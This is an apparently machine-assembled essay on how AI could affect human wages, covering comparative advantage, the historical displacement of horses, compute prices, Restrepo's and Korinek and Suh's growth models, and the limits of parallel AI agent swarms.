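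Employers also have to spend time on the people they hire. If the AI needs one minute to explain each letter to her and check the result, that minute costs $6.67 when compute is $400 an hour, and her wage ceiling falls from $20 to $13.33. If it needs three minutes, her wage ceiling is zero whatever compute costs, because the AI could have written the letter itself in that time. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares this to a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients, an offer most parents would refuse even if the toddler worked for free.

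Checking can also work in her favour, if the AI's letters are the ones that need it. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) adds the wages of human reviewers to the price of compute when it compares an AI's cost with a person's. If someone on the same wage as her has to spend 12 minutes reviewing each of the AI's letters, each letter costs $20 plus a fifth of an hour's pay. Her wage ceiling then rises to $25, but only for as long as the AI's work needs human review.

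The order of the work can also lead a firm to give the AI steps that a person does more cheaply, as Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. Suppose an AI does the first and last of three steps in a report, and the middle step costs $8 if a person does it and $12 if the AI does. If the AI does all three, someone checks only the finished report. If the person does the middle step, someone also has to check the AI's first step before she starts. If that extra check costs $10, the firm saves $6 by having the AI do the middle step, provided the AI is reliable enough to do all three steps without a check in between.

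Some evidence suggests that firms already work like this. Demirer and colleagues compared similar steps in different workflows and found that AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. They had to use a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order, but AI's steps also clustered together in a second dataset, where practitioners had documented the order themselves.

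People can also be worth hiring because they make a team work better. In another example from Imas and colleagues, the AI is twice as productive as people at every task, so under the basic rule firms would pay people at most half the compute price. People can earn 60% of the compute price elsewhere, so nobody would take the job if firms paid only for task skills. Firms hire people anyway because they are better than the AI at coordinating, which matters more in a larger firm. As the AI gets better at coordinating, firms pay people less for this advantage, and they stop employing people shortly before the AI catches up.

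If the legal minimum wage is $15 an hour, compute has to cost at least $300 an hour for a firm to hire the letter writer legally. When compute costs between $160 and $300, a firm would be willing to pay her enough to live on, but that wage would be illegal.

In a 1965 lecture, excerpted in Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, the economist Yale Brozen blamed this kind of gap for unemployment at the time. The US federal minimum wage had risen from 29% of the average manufacturing wage in 1949 to 51% in 1963, and teenage unemployment was four times the adult rate. He thought automation would help by making unskilled workers productive enough to be worth the legal wage. Even if he was right about 1965, abolishing the minimum wage would do little for someone whose wage ceiling is 5 cents.

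### What happened to the horses

The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026). By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms. Many people who worry about AI expect demand for human workers to fall in the same way.

Demand for horses had held up well when earlier machines arrived. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how the railway between Liverpool and Manchester reduced the daily coaches on that route from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But the railways also brought far more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses took them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

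The tractor was different because it could do nearly everything a horse did. In the same essay's example, a horse can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is worse at both but has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If it ploughs one acre, the tractor is free to haul another ten ton-miles. Keeping the horse makes sense only if the profit on those ten ton-miles is more than the cost of keeping it for a day, and eventually the profit was no longer enough to cover that cost.

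Cheaper feed didn't keep horses in work either. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, so a horse's work had to earn less to pay for its feed. The essay's author suggests in the comments that shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time didn't become cheaper in the same way. For people, rent could stay high even if AI made most other things cheap.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that it was "nonsensical" to think machines could have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in everything. They're right, since neither machines nor people can have the lower opportunity cost at every task. But horses also kept a comparative advantage over tractors at some tasks, and tractors still replaced most of them on farms.

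*What about the horses* replies that horses and engines were nearly perfect substitutes, meaning that engines beat horses by about the same factor at every task. AI's lead over people is likely to vary more. If one AI can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, people can specialise in economics. Specialising raises the ceiling on their wages to half the price of compute. But if that price is $1, the ceiling is still only 50 cents, so varied abilities can't protect wages when compute is cheap enough. The post acknowledges that its argument is "not a mathematical deduction", and that the prices of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

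Economists were arguing about this comparison long before modern AI. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, used the replacement of horses by tractors to criticise the usual measure of labour productivity, output divided by the number of workers. The harvest per horse goes up when farmers replace horses with tractors, but the horses don't benefit. A few years later he predicted that the role of people in production would shrink just as the role of horses was "first diminished and then eliminated".

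Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was more optimistic. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) summarises the first chapter of his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, which also starts with horses. In Simon's model, firms make one good from labour and capital. Each unit takes an amount a of labour and b of capital, and at a wage w and an interest rate r, competition makes the cost equal to the price:

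w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

If a and b are both 0.5 and the interest rate is 10%, the wage is 0.90. If an invention then reduces the capital needed to 0.45, producing the good becomes profitable, firms compete for workers, and the wage rises to 1.01. Workers get the whole benefit because labour is the only input whose supply is fixed.

Simon saw one exception, which was that a process that replaces labour with a lot more capital could make capital scarce, raise interest rates and lower wages. AI might be such a process. Suppose it makes a unit of the good from 0.8 units of capital and no labour. Investors can then earn 25%, so firms that still employ people also have to pay 25% for their capital, and the wage they can afford falls from 0.90 to 0.75. More saving wouldn't bring the interest rate back down, because the new process never runs short of workers.

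In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, Simon wrote that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment, and pointed out that US unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid progress. But he wrote that he was concerned with his own generation and his children's, so he wasn't making a prediction about 2026.

### How people differ from horses

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, point out that people can live on income from capital they own, and can vote for a share of it if they own none. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and in 2014 each resident received $1,884. They add that people, unlike horses, can revolt. These are good reasons to think that people needn't starve, but they don't make anyone's work more valuable. A resident who stopped working would get the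 same dividend. Ownership is also very unequal, and the poorer half of the population has generally owned about 5% of all wealth or less.

People, unlike horses, also own themselves. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that Ricardo's theory doesn't apply to horses because it assumes that both sides can refuse to trade, and horses couldn't. England could always go back to making its own wine, so trade could only make it better off. A person can turn down a bad wage, but to support herself without trading she needs land and tools, and most people today have neither.

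Economic Forces argues that the demand for human work can disappear only if nobody buys anything that a person helped to make, ship or sell. Suppose that 85% of spending goes to things made without any human work, and that at least 30% of the remaining 15% pays for human work. People would earn at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of everything spent. The calculation is correct, but the 15% and the 30% are assumptions, and AI could reduce both. If people earn about 60% of national income today, the economy would have to grow to about 13 times its current size for a 4.5% share to equal what they earn now in total.

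Unlimited demand doesn't guarantee work for people either. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but this didn't create work for horses. For people to have work, the spending has to go to things that they make more cheaply than AI does, or that customers want from a person. Most of the few jobs left for horses, such as racing and giving pony rides, exist because customers specifically want a horse.

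Finally, people can learn new tasks. A farmer could learn to drive a tractor, but a horse couldn't. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* explains that this has worked so well until now because every machine, from the potter's wheel to the jet engine, needed something to control it, nearly always a human brain. Each new machine therefore took away physical work but created mental work. AI may be the first machine that can also do the controlling.

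Langlois recounts that in 1960 Simon expected people to remain comparatively good at using their brains as flexible, general-purpose problem solvers, using their senses and hands flexibly, and walking over rough ground. AI has since made its greatest progress on the first of these, while robots still lag behind people on the other two. Langlois expected that it would continue to make economic sense to build narrowly specialised machines, but today's leading language models are general-purpose.

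New tasks help workers only if the AI's lead is smaller at those tasks than at the old ones. If the letter writer finds a task at which the AI is only four times better than she is, her wage ceiling rises from $20 to $100 an hour when the compute price is $400, but from 5 cents to 25 cents when it is $1. This is why economists who are optimistic about wages, such as Noah Smith, base so much of their argument on compute staying scarce.

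## What happens to wages when an AI can be copied?

A firm that employs a brilliant lawyer has to ration her time. If an AI is just as good, the firm can run as many copies as it can rent compute for. Anyone who predicts that human wages will stay high or collapse therefore has to explain why compute would stay expensive or get cheap, respectively.

### Will compute stay scarce?

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, makes the optimists' case. Suppose an AI doctor using one unit of compute creates $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment, and a human doctor creates only $200. If the same unit could create $2,000 in electrical engineering, using it to see a patient gives up $1,000. So the human doctor keeps her job, even though the AI is five times better at it. Smith thinks she might also earn a lot, because if AI raised average income to $10 million a year, rich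 people would readily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

The example works only if nobody can get a second unit of compute cheaply. If a second unit costs $100, the owner can use the first for engineering and the second to see patients. By the hiring rule, the human doctor could then earn at most $20 for the hour, because she does a fifth of the work that $100 of compute does.

Smith replies that abundant AI makes society richer, and that a richer society spends more on whatever AI does best. This raises the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else, and he thinks that cost can rise without limit. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, adds that running more copies increases demand for compute and raises its price. Wages fall relative to that price until people are cheaper than AI for some tasks. He also expects new tasks to appear, because a bigger economy leads to more specialized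 work and new goods, and because lower wages give firms a reason to look for work that suits people.

Hendrickson's argument gives more reason to expect that people will have jobs than that they will keep their current pay, because in it they stay employable by becoming cheaper relative to compute. He acknowledges that wages might fall to subsistence level, and that comparative advantage would then be little comfort.

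The critics' main argument is that people can manufacture compute. When something is profitable to make, companies make more of it until its price is close to the cost of production. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens if AI can suddenly do a large group of tasks but there aren't enough chips to run it. At first, compute earns as much as the people it could replace, so investors put all their new money into chips and data centres. Each addition replaces more people, and wages fall. Once people no longer do any of those tasks, wages start rising again, because the machines' growing output makes the remaining human work more valuable. The return on compute keeps falling until it matches the return on other investments. Korinek and Suh warn that this could take a long time, and wages recover only if there is still work for people to do.

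Smith doubts that compute will ever be easy to make. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and points out that energy prices have changed little. He concludes that something other than energy must be limiting the supply. But an expensive factory can still make compute cheaper if it produces enough. *A price list for 2036* cites an analysis in which the price of a token fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices for mid-tier models halved every 1.55 years. At that rate, a copy that costs $400 an hour, as in the letter-writer example, would cost $1 an hour after about 13 years. Part of the fall comes from more efficient software rather than cheaper chips, but both lower the wage ceiling. Prices for the best models have hardly fallen, because developers keep using more compute to run them.

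For now, the world can run far fewer AI copies than there are human workers. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that in early 2026 the world could run about 6.8 million AI workers, each writing 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. There are roughly 3.5 billion human workers, about 500 times as many. But copies can be scarce without being expensive. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens, each AI worker would cost $14.40 an hour, not counting the cost of the tokens it reads. That would already be a low ceiling on the wages of any professional whose work a copy could do at the same speed.

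### What happens if compute keeps growing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, takes the question to its limit. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it gets enough compute, and that the world's supply of compute grows forever. For each kind of work, the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the amount that people do, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is the compute an AI needs to match one unit of human work. In the earlier example, the AI writes 20 letters in an hour and a person writes one, so α for an hour of her letter writing is 1/20 of an hour of a copy's time. For code it is 1/100.

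Restrepo allows α to be very large but assumes it is always finite. He applies this assumption even to therapy, arguing that a patient might trade the human touch for a system that has complete information about her, works without fatigue and matches the best therapists in the world.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. **Bottleneck work** must expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. **Supplementary work** can stay fixed while output keeps growing. It may include crafts, hospitality and customer support, and he suspects it includes the work of academic economists.

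His first result, which seems to contradict Ricardo, is that AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. Suppose AI generates electricity and people, who have a comparative advantage in deliveries, can make 1,000 of them a day. If the economy needs one delivery for every unit of electricity, then once AI generates 1,000 units a day, more electricity is useless without more deliveries. Only compute can grow, so its owners have to use some of it for deliveries too.

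In Ricardo's theory of trade, when a very large country trades with a very small one, only the small country has to specialise completely. The large country makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative prices. As compute grows, AI becomes like the large country and people like the small one, so AI's costs determine the relative prices of what they produce.

From then on, a person's work is useful only because it saves compute. An hour that she spends on letters frees 1/20 of an hour of a copy's time, which can go to anything else the economy needs. If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

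Y = v × (Q + H)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the compute that everybody's work saves, and v is the output from one more unit of compute. To calculate H, Restrepo assumes that each person does whichever of her possible tasks would take an AI the most compute. The letter writer therefore counts as 1/20 of a copy, not 1/100.

Before AI can do everything, output may depend on something more like compute multiplied by labour, so that more compute makes each worker more valuable. When output depends on compute plus labour instead, more compute doesn't raise a worker's value.

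Her wage is v times the compute she saves. This is the wage ceiling from the hiring rule, measured in goods instead of dollars, so it already accounts for any fall in prices. Competition between employers keeps her wage from falling below this ceiling.

In the long run v, the value of a unit of compute, settles at a fixed level above zero. Once compute can do all the work, doubling compute doubles output, so each unit remains as useful as before. Smith is therefore right that compute never becomes worthless, however much there is. But in this model its value doesn't rise without limit either, because the extra compute also makes the extra things a richer society wants to buy.

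Suppose 100 letter writers together save as much compute as five copies of the AI use. The **labour share**, the part of national income paid to people for their work, then depends on how many copies are running.

| Copies running | Total output, in units of what one copy produces | Total wages, in the same units | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 4,995 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |

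Labour's share of income approaches zero even though nobody's wage falls. In the last row, output would fall by a thousandth if every letter writer stopped working, which is why Restrepo's paper is called "We Won't Be Missed".

The limit also applies to supplementary work. Firms may leave some of it entirely to people, but those people must earn less than the cost of the compute that would replace them, or firms would automate it. According to Restrepo, firms leave such work to people because so many are available to do it that wages stay low.

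Wages would grow faster if AI also did scientific research. Restrepo's model then multiplies output, including the output of people's work, by a level of technology that rises as compute grows. Suppose compute grows by 20% a year but technology by only 10%, because ideas get harder to find. Wages would then also grow by 10% a year, doubling about every seven years. Output would grow by 30% a year, so the labour share would still tend to zero.

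### Could workers end up poorer than before?

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below what they were before AI. To show this, he imagines a "no-AGI zone" where a group of people go back to producing things the old way.

Imagine a country where 1,000 workers produced 1,000 loaves of bread a day before AI arrived. Ten typical workers who moved into the zone could still produce ten loaves a day. Suppose these ten earn only eight loaves between them in the AI economy. In a competitive market their pay equals what they add to output, so the country would lose eight loaves and gain ten if they moved. But in an efficient economy no such move could increase total output, so the ten workers must already be earning at least ten loaves.

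The proof is about the total, so some workers can lose as long as others gain at least as much. It also assumes that the people in the zone need nothing except each other. If they need a field, they compete with the AI economy for it. Suppose a data centre would pay five loaves a day for the field. Moving the workers then loses the country their output in the AI economy plus those five loaves, so the proof shows only that they earn at least five loaves a day.

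Restrepo acknowledges this, but thinks AI would help increase the supply of land and energy. He shows that even if it didn't, the total of wages and rents would not fall, which is good news for workers who own land but not for those who rent their homes.

Smith has the same worry. Chips are specific to AI, but AI and people both need energy, and he thinks AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. He compares this with the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and households sometimes go short. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he made clear that he had only ever said good jobs were possible, and only if something limits AI without limiting people. He now wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

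Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic about wages than Restrepo, even before they consider land. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do increasingly complex tasks over time. At first this raises wages, because machines produce more of everything else and human work becomes the scarce input. Later, workers crowd into the few remaining tasks, and wages fall.

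Whether wages rise or collapse depends on whether there is a limit to how complex tasks can be. If there is no limit, and automation is slow enough compared with saving and investment, wages rise forever. If there is a limit, wages collapse. In one illustration, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages grow until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. They reach their lowest point when machines can do 91% of tasks, so people can lose most of their pay while there are still tasks that only they can do. In another illustration, machines become able to do every task within 20 years, and wages collapse before output growth reaches its eventual rate of 18% a year.

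One paper proves that total wages can't fall below their old level, and the other proves that they collapse. Both results can hold because the papers assume different economies. The first and last rows of this table are the same in any version of Korinek and Suh's basic model that uses their productivity setting, while the middle row depends on the values they chose to represent today's economy.

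| Economy | Wage | Yearly return on a unit of capital |
|---|---|---|
| People do every task without machines | 0.50 | 0 |
| Today, with machines able to do 61% of tasks | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| Machines can do every task | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Restrepo's starting point resembles the first row, because people are the only input in his economy before AI. Full automation does not lower the wage from that level. Korinek and Suh start from the second row, where workers already use machines that make their labour nearly three times as valuable, and full automation cuts the wage by 64%.

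To keep today's wages, a no-AGI zone would need to keep today's machines. But once machines can do everything, their owners can earn 0.50 on each unit outside the zone, up from 0.16. The zone would have to match that return, which would leave only 0.50 for the wage. Herbert Simon's exception from the 1960s works the same way.

Korinek and Suh's comparison is the relevant one for someone wondering what will happen to her current salary, since hardly anybody works without machines today. It leaves out income from owning machines, which would rise. Like Restrepo, Korinek and Suh find that wages can recover if AI speeds up research enough.

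They also confirm that scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. They take their most favourable scenario, in which some tasks always remain for people and wages rise forever, and add a resource in fixed supply that receives 10% of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years people have lost all their scarcity value. An endless supply of human tasks no longer protects wages, because the fixed resource holds back investment while automation continues.

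### Gradually or suddenly

Wages could take very different paths to the same long-run level. Restrepo describes two extremes, depending on what holds automation back.

In the first case, AI can do nearly everything, but there isn't enough compute to use it everywhere, so firms use it first for the tasks that need the least compute. The wage of a worker who does three kinds of task slips while AI takes over the first, then recovers once she has moved to the other two. AI starts on her last task only once her wage has risen to the cost of the compute that would replace her. Her wage never drops suddenly, and total wages rise throughout.

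In the second case, compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for someone to work out how to automate a task. Suppose a specialist earns $200 an hour because nobody else can do her work at any price. Then a new model can do it at her speed for $14.40 an hour. If she has no other task to move to, her wage falls to $14.40 at once. Colleagues whose work AI still can't do may get a large rise at the same time, because their work is now the bottleneck.

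When AI takes over one of a worker's tasks, her pay can fall even if she has other tasks left, provided AI does the task only slightly more cheaply than people. She then faces more competition for the remaining work, while the economy gains too little to create much new demand. A mediocre customer-service bot may therefore be worse for wages than a brilliant one. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly concludes that automation could be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them.

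Restrepo expects the real path to mix the two paths, and there are signs of both. The 6.8 million AI workers suggest that compute is scarce. Mathematics looks more like the second path. Leech and colleagues estimated that the compute for each of OpenAI's results on open problems cost only $100 to $1,000. If that's right, the price of compute wasn't the obstacle, and until recently machines couldn't have produced those proofs at any price.

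### If machines can't do physical work

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that seeing and moving, which people find easy, take machines far more computation than arithmetic or logic. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model by separating physical work from mental work. In Bara's main result, some essential physical work cannot be automated at any cost. If physical work accounts for half the value of output, the labour share then settles at 50% instead of zero, and wages rise along with the economy.

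This depends on whether the work is impossible to automate or only takes a very large amount of compute. If it only takes compute, growth in compute will eventually make automation possible. Bara gives an example in which matching an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as matching an hour of mental work. With compute growing by about 22% a year, AI takes over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92, at which point labour's share of income falls to zero. If compute doubled every year, AI would take over the physical work after 27 years.

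Physical work is unlikely to require infinite compute. A plumber's body does the job on a few thousand calories a day, so no law of nature prevents a machine from doing it, and robots have improved quickly over the past year. Bara's other condition is more plausible. If the world's supply of compute stops growing, for lack of energy or because governments cap it, people could indefinitely keep the physical work that takes the most compute to automate. The labour share would then depend on how much compute was available when growth stopped.

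### How far away is the limit?

Restrepo uses estimates of computing power to show how small people's share could become. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and all the world's computers at 10²¹, which is equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second, or 80,000 to 8 million times as many as today's computers. The number of doublings needed to catch up is

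log₂(80,000) ≈ 16 to log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 23

By Restrepo's figures, computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace, computers would match all human brains in 44 to 62 years. If computing power doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years. Bara uses a higher figure for the world's AI compute in 2025, 10²². Starting from that figure, about three fewer doublings would be needed.

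When computers match the combined computing power of all human brains, the labour share in Restrepo's formula is at most 50%. After seven more doublings of computer power, it is below 1%. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, about 110 doublings from today, so people's share could shrink much further.

But these dates depend on the assumption that an AI needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work. Korinek and Suh point out that a basic computer adds two numbers in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. The brain's operation count is a better guide for vision, because machines also need a great deal of computation to see. In Restrepo's own model, wages depend on α, the compute that an AI needs for a particular piece of work. Better software can reduce α without any new chips, while the number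 of operations in a brain stays the same.

The estimate of 6.8 million AI workers is at least 68 times the number of brains that Restrepo's figures allow for, and nine doublings would bring it to about 3.5 billion, the number of workers in the world. But this estimate has the opposite fault, because it counts any copy that writes text all day as a worker, whether or not it could do a job. Nobody has yet measured α across a whole economy, so any date for the limit is a guess.

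### A partly automated economy in 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Anthropic Institute, looks at a much nearer date. It models the US economy up to 2030, when AI does some mental work but no physical work, and gives no probabilities for its three scenarios.

| Scenario | US output in 2030 compared with no AI | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
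| Modest | 1.6% higher | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 56.1% |
| Extreme | 32.4% higher | 45.2% |

In an extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030 and the economy is growing by 15% a year. Nearly one in five people in mental occupations is unemployed. Wages in those occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of construction, where builders can start more projects and need more people on site if AI speeds up designs and permits.

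The model's output and income shares imply that total pay in 2030 would be about $20 trillion with or without AI, while capital income would rise from about $13 trillion to $24 trillion. This effect on pay is much milder than the collapse in Korinek and Suh, mainly because programmers who lose their jobs can become electricians. Korinek and colleagues don't extend the model beyond 2030 because it leaves out advances in robotics, which could remove that option.

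The results also depend on how easily investors can add capital, such as data centres. The website The State of AI reports that when Korinek and colleagues halved the responsiveness of capital, the average wage fell to 9.2% below its level without AI in the extreme scenario and 1.6% below in the substantial one. Wages fall because AI still pushes people out of their old tasks, but with less capital there is less extra output to make their new tasks valuable.

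Restricting data centres, as Smith proposes, could lower wages in a partly automated economy by making capital scarce. Even in Restrepo's model of a fully automated economy, more compute never reduces total wages as long as people and compute are the only scarce inputs. Restrictions help workers when data centres would otherwise take land and energy that people need, so the case for restrictions depends on how scarce land and energy are.

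Korinek and Suh consider a different restriction, which limits the tasks that firms may automate. In their 20-year scenario, a government that starts to slow automation in year 14 can keep wages growing when they would otherwise collapse. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the country produces only a small fraction of what it could have.

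## Can many copies work on every part of a problem at once?

A thousand copies of an AI can do a thousand pieces of work at the same time, but only if no piece has to wait for another. And because the copies have the same parameters, they may all make the same mistakes. How much better a group of copies can do than a single copy depends largely on these two limits and on how well the copies work together.

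### Work that has to wait

Suppose a project takes one worker 100 hours. The firm can divide 95 of those hours among as many workers as it likes. The other five go to steps that have to happen in order, because each needs the result of the one before. With N equally fast workers, the project takes

T = 5 + 95/N hours

| Copies working | Hours to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 5.95 |
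| 1,000 | 5.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 |

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. The first 100 copies save 94 hours, and the next 900 save less than one hour more.

Now suppose a person does the five hours of sequential work, which an AI could do in half an hour. If the firm keeps her on those steps and a thousand copies do the rest, the project takes 5.1 hours. Her steps then take up 98% of the project's time, up from 5%, even though she works as fast as before. If the AI does everything, the project takes 36 minutes.

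The effect on her pay depends on whether the AI can do her steps. If it can't, she is doing bottleneck work, and the firm would pay extra for someone who needed four hours instead of five. If it can, replacing her gets the project finished four and a half hours sooner, so she might lose the job even if she worked for nothing. The time saved matters a great deal to a hospital waiting for a diagnosis, but not to a client who won't open the report until Monday.

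Real projects seldom divide neatly into two blocks. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates projects as networks of steps, where a step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. The workers are AI agents, which carry out a long series of actions by themselves, and a group of agents working in parallel is called a swarm. A swarm of any size needs at least as much time as the longest chain of dependent steps takes. A hundred one-hour steps could take two hours if 99 of them depend only on the first, or 100 hours if each depends on the previous one.

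AI research contains many such chains. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, argues that progress in mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, whereas machine learning also needs experiments. Training a model takes time, and researchers often can't plan the next experiment until they see the result. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, 许's account of an interview with Brown, reports that he thinks even a threefold speedup of research would be enormous, though he doesn't rule out a speedup of 50% or a tenfold one.

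*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. Some of the extra tokens may have improved each experiment, so useful research could have grown more than 1.6-fold, but it is unlikely to have grown anywhere near 124-fold.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

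Suppose eleven judges each decide cases correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes have nothing to do with one another. A majority is wrong only if at least six of them are wrong about the same case, which rarely happens. The chance that the majority is right is

C(11,6) × 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁵ + … + C(11,11) × 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.99

where C(11,6) is the number of ways to choose six judges from eleven. So eleven fairly good judges make one excellent court. But if all eleven make exactly the same mistakes, every vote is unanimous and the court is right 80% of the time, like any one of its members. The unanimity might even make people trust it more.

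**Correlated errors** are mistakes that several workers or copies tend to make on the same cases. The errors of copies of one model are usually neither fully independent nor identical, because the copies choose their words partly at random and a firm can give them different instructions or documents. Suppose that every copy gets the same one case in ten wrong, and that on each of the other cases every copy independently has an eight-in-nine chance of being right. Each copy is then right 80% of the time. A majority vote of eleven copies gets almost all of the other cases right but still misses the shared one in ten, so it scores about 90%, and so would a majority vote of a million.

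People also make correlated errors, especially if they went to the same law school. Imas and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which groups of varied problem solvers outperformed groups of the best ones, because the best ones shared blind spots. An employer can hire people with different training, but copies of the same model all have the same training.

Correlated errors matter less when somebody can recognise a right answer. If each copy has a 1% chance of finding a proof, and their attempts are independent, then 500 copies have a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. One proof that survives checking is enough, so a majority of copies don't have to find it. This is one reason large swarms suit mathematics better than, say, judging job applicants, where a firm might wait years to find out whether a decision was right. Even in mathematics, the copies have to try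 different things, because if all 500 always made the same attempt, their combined chance would still be 1%.

### How much do extra agents add?

Early studies of agents working together had discouraging results. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues in which multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Agents worked at cross purposes, lost information during handoffs, and checked results badly. Another 2025 study, by Kim and colleagues, found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks whose steps had to happen in order. Uncoordinated agents multiplied errors from earlier steps by a factor of up to 17.2.

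The second study is more informative because Kim and colleagues measured what changed when agents were added, while the first study's high failure rate may only mean that the tasks were hard. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, but the reasons for failure sound like those in human offices, and better models don't automatically remove them.

The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes research which found that teams of agents do better than single agents largely because they use more compute, with some important exceptions. A fair test therefore has to compare a team with a single agent that is allowed to think for longer.

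The philosopher Toby Ord made that comparison in September 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four wrote only half as many as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. More generally, Ord found that multiplying the number of agents by N achieves as much as giving one agent

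N^λ times as many tokens

with λ between 0.48 and 0.68. If the agents were as good as one long-thinking agent, λ would be 1. Economists use the same symbol for research teams and call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, because people who work on the same problem get in each other's way.

| Agents | Equivalent for one agent |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 to 2.6 times as many tokens |
| 10 | 3 to 5 times |
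| 100 | 9 to 23 times |
| 10,000 | 83 to 525 times |

The last row is roughly the size of the swarm OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Patel (2026) reports in *Noam Brown* that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens. He calculates that a person thinking full-time would need about 4,000 years to get through that many tokens.

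If Ord's range held for such a large swarm, a single agent writing at the same speed could have done as well in ten months to five years, using between a 120th and a 19th of the tokens. That is a long extrapolation from small swarms, and Brown told Patel that there isn't yet very good science on scaling to this size. He agreed that many agents are less efficient than one, because no single agent has all the context, but said that nobody wants to wait three years for an answer.

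Brown also thinks people give the swarm too much credit. According to 许, Brown estimates that using many agents contributed at most 10% to the Navier–Stokes result, and that the main cause was a very capable general model. Imas and colleagues apply this estimate to recent breakthroughs in general, although Brown was talking about one result. Brown's estimate is a researcher's judgement, not a measurement, but he has little reason to play down the systems he builds.

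Naam is the most sceptical. He thinks adding agents speeds up work, but that extra agents very quickly become less useful for solving harder problems and may stop helping altogether. He would therefore not expect a billion copies of today's models to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He admits there is less experimental data than he would like.

But Imas and colleagues point out that Ord's λ probably understates the economic value of swarms, because it measures tokens, not how soon the work is finished. A firm that has to repair its website before the shops open might well pay for twice the tokens to halve the time. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, since swarms that work this well make it more likely that AI research will speed itself up.

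Agents may also get better at working together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that as tasks get longer, the benefits of parallel work will become too large to ignore, and that agents do better when they share what they have learned. Today, developers often assign each agent's role by hand. OpenAI researchers have found that training agents to divide the work is difficult because they easily settle into working separately.

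Some results were mixed even when the agents managed to build something together. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how the coding company Cursor had a swarm write a web browser from scratch. This showed that a swarm could do it, but the browser fell far short of polished software.

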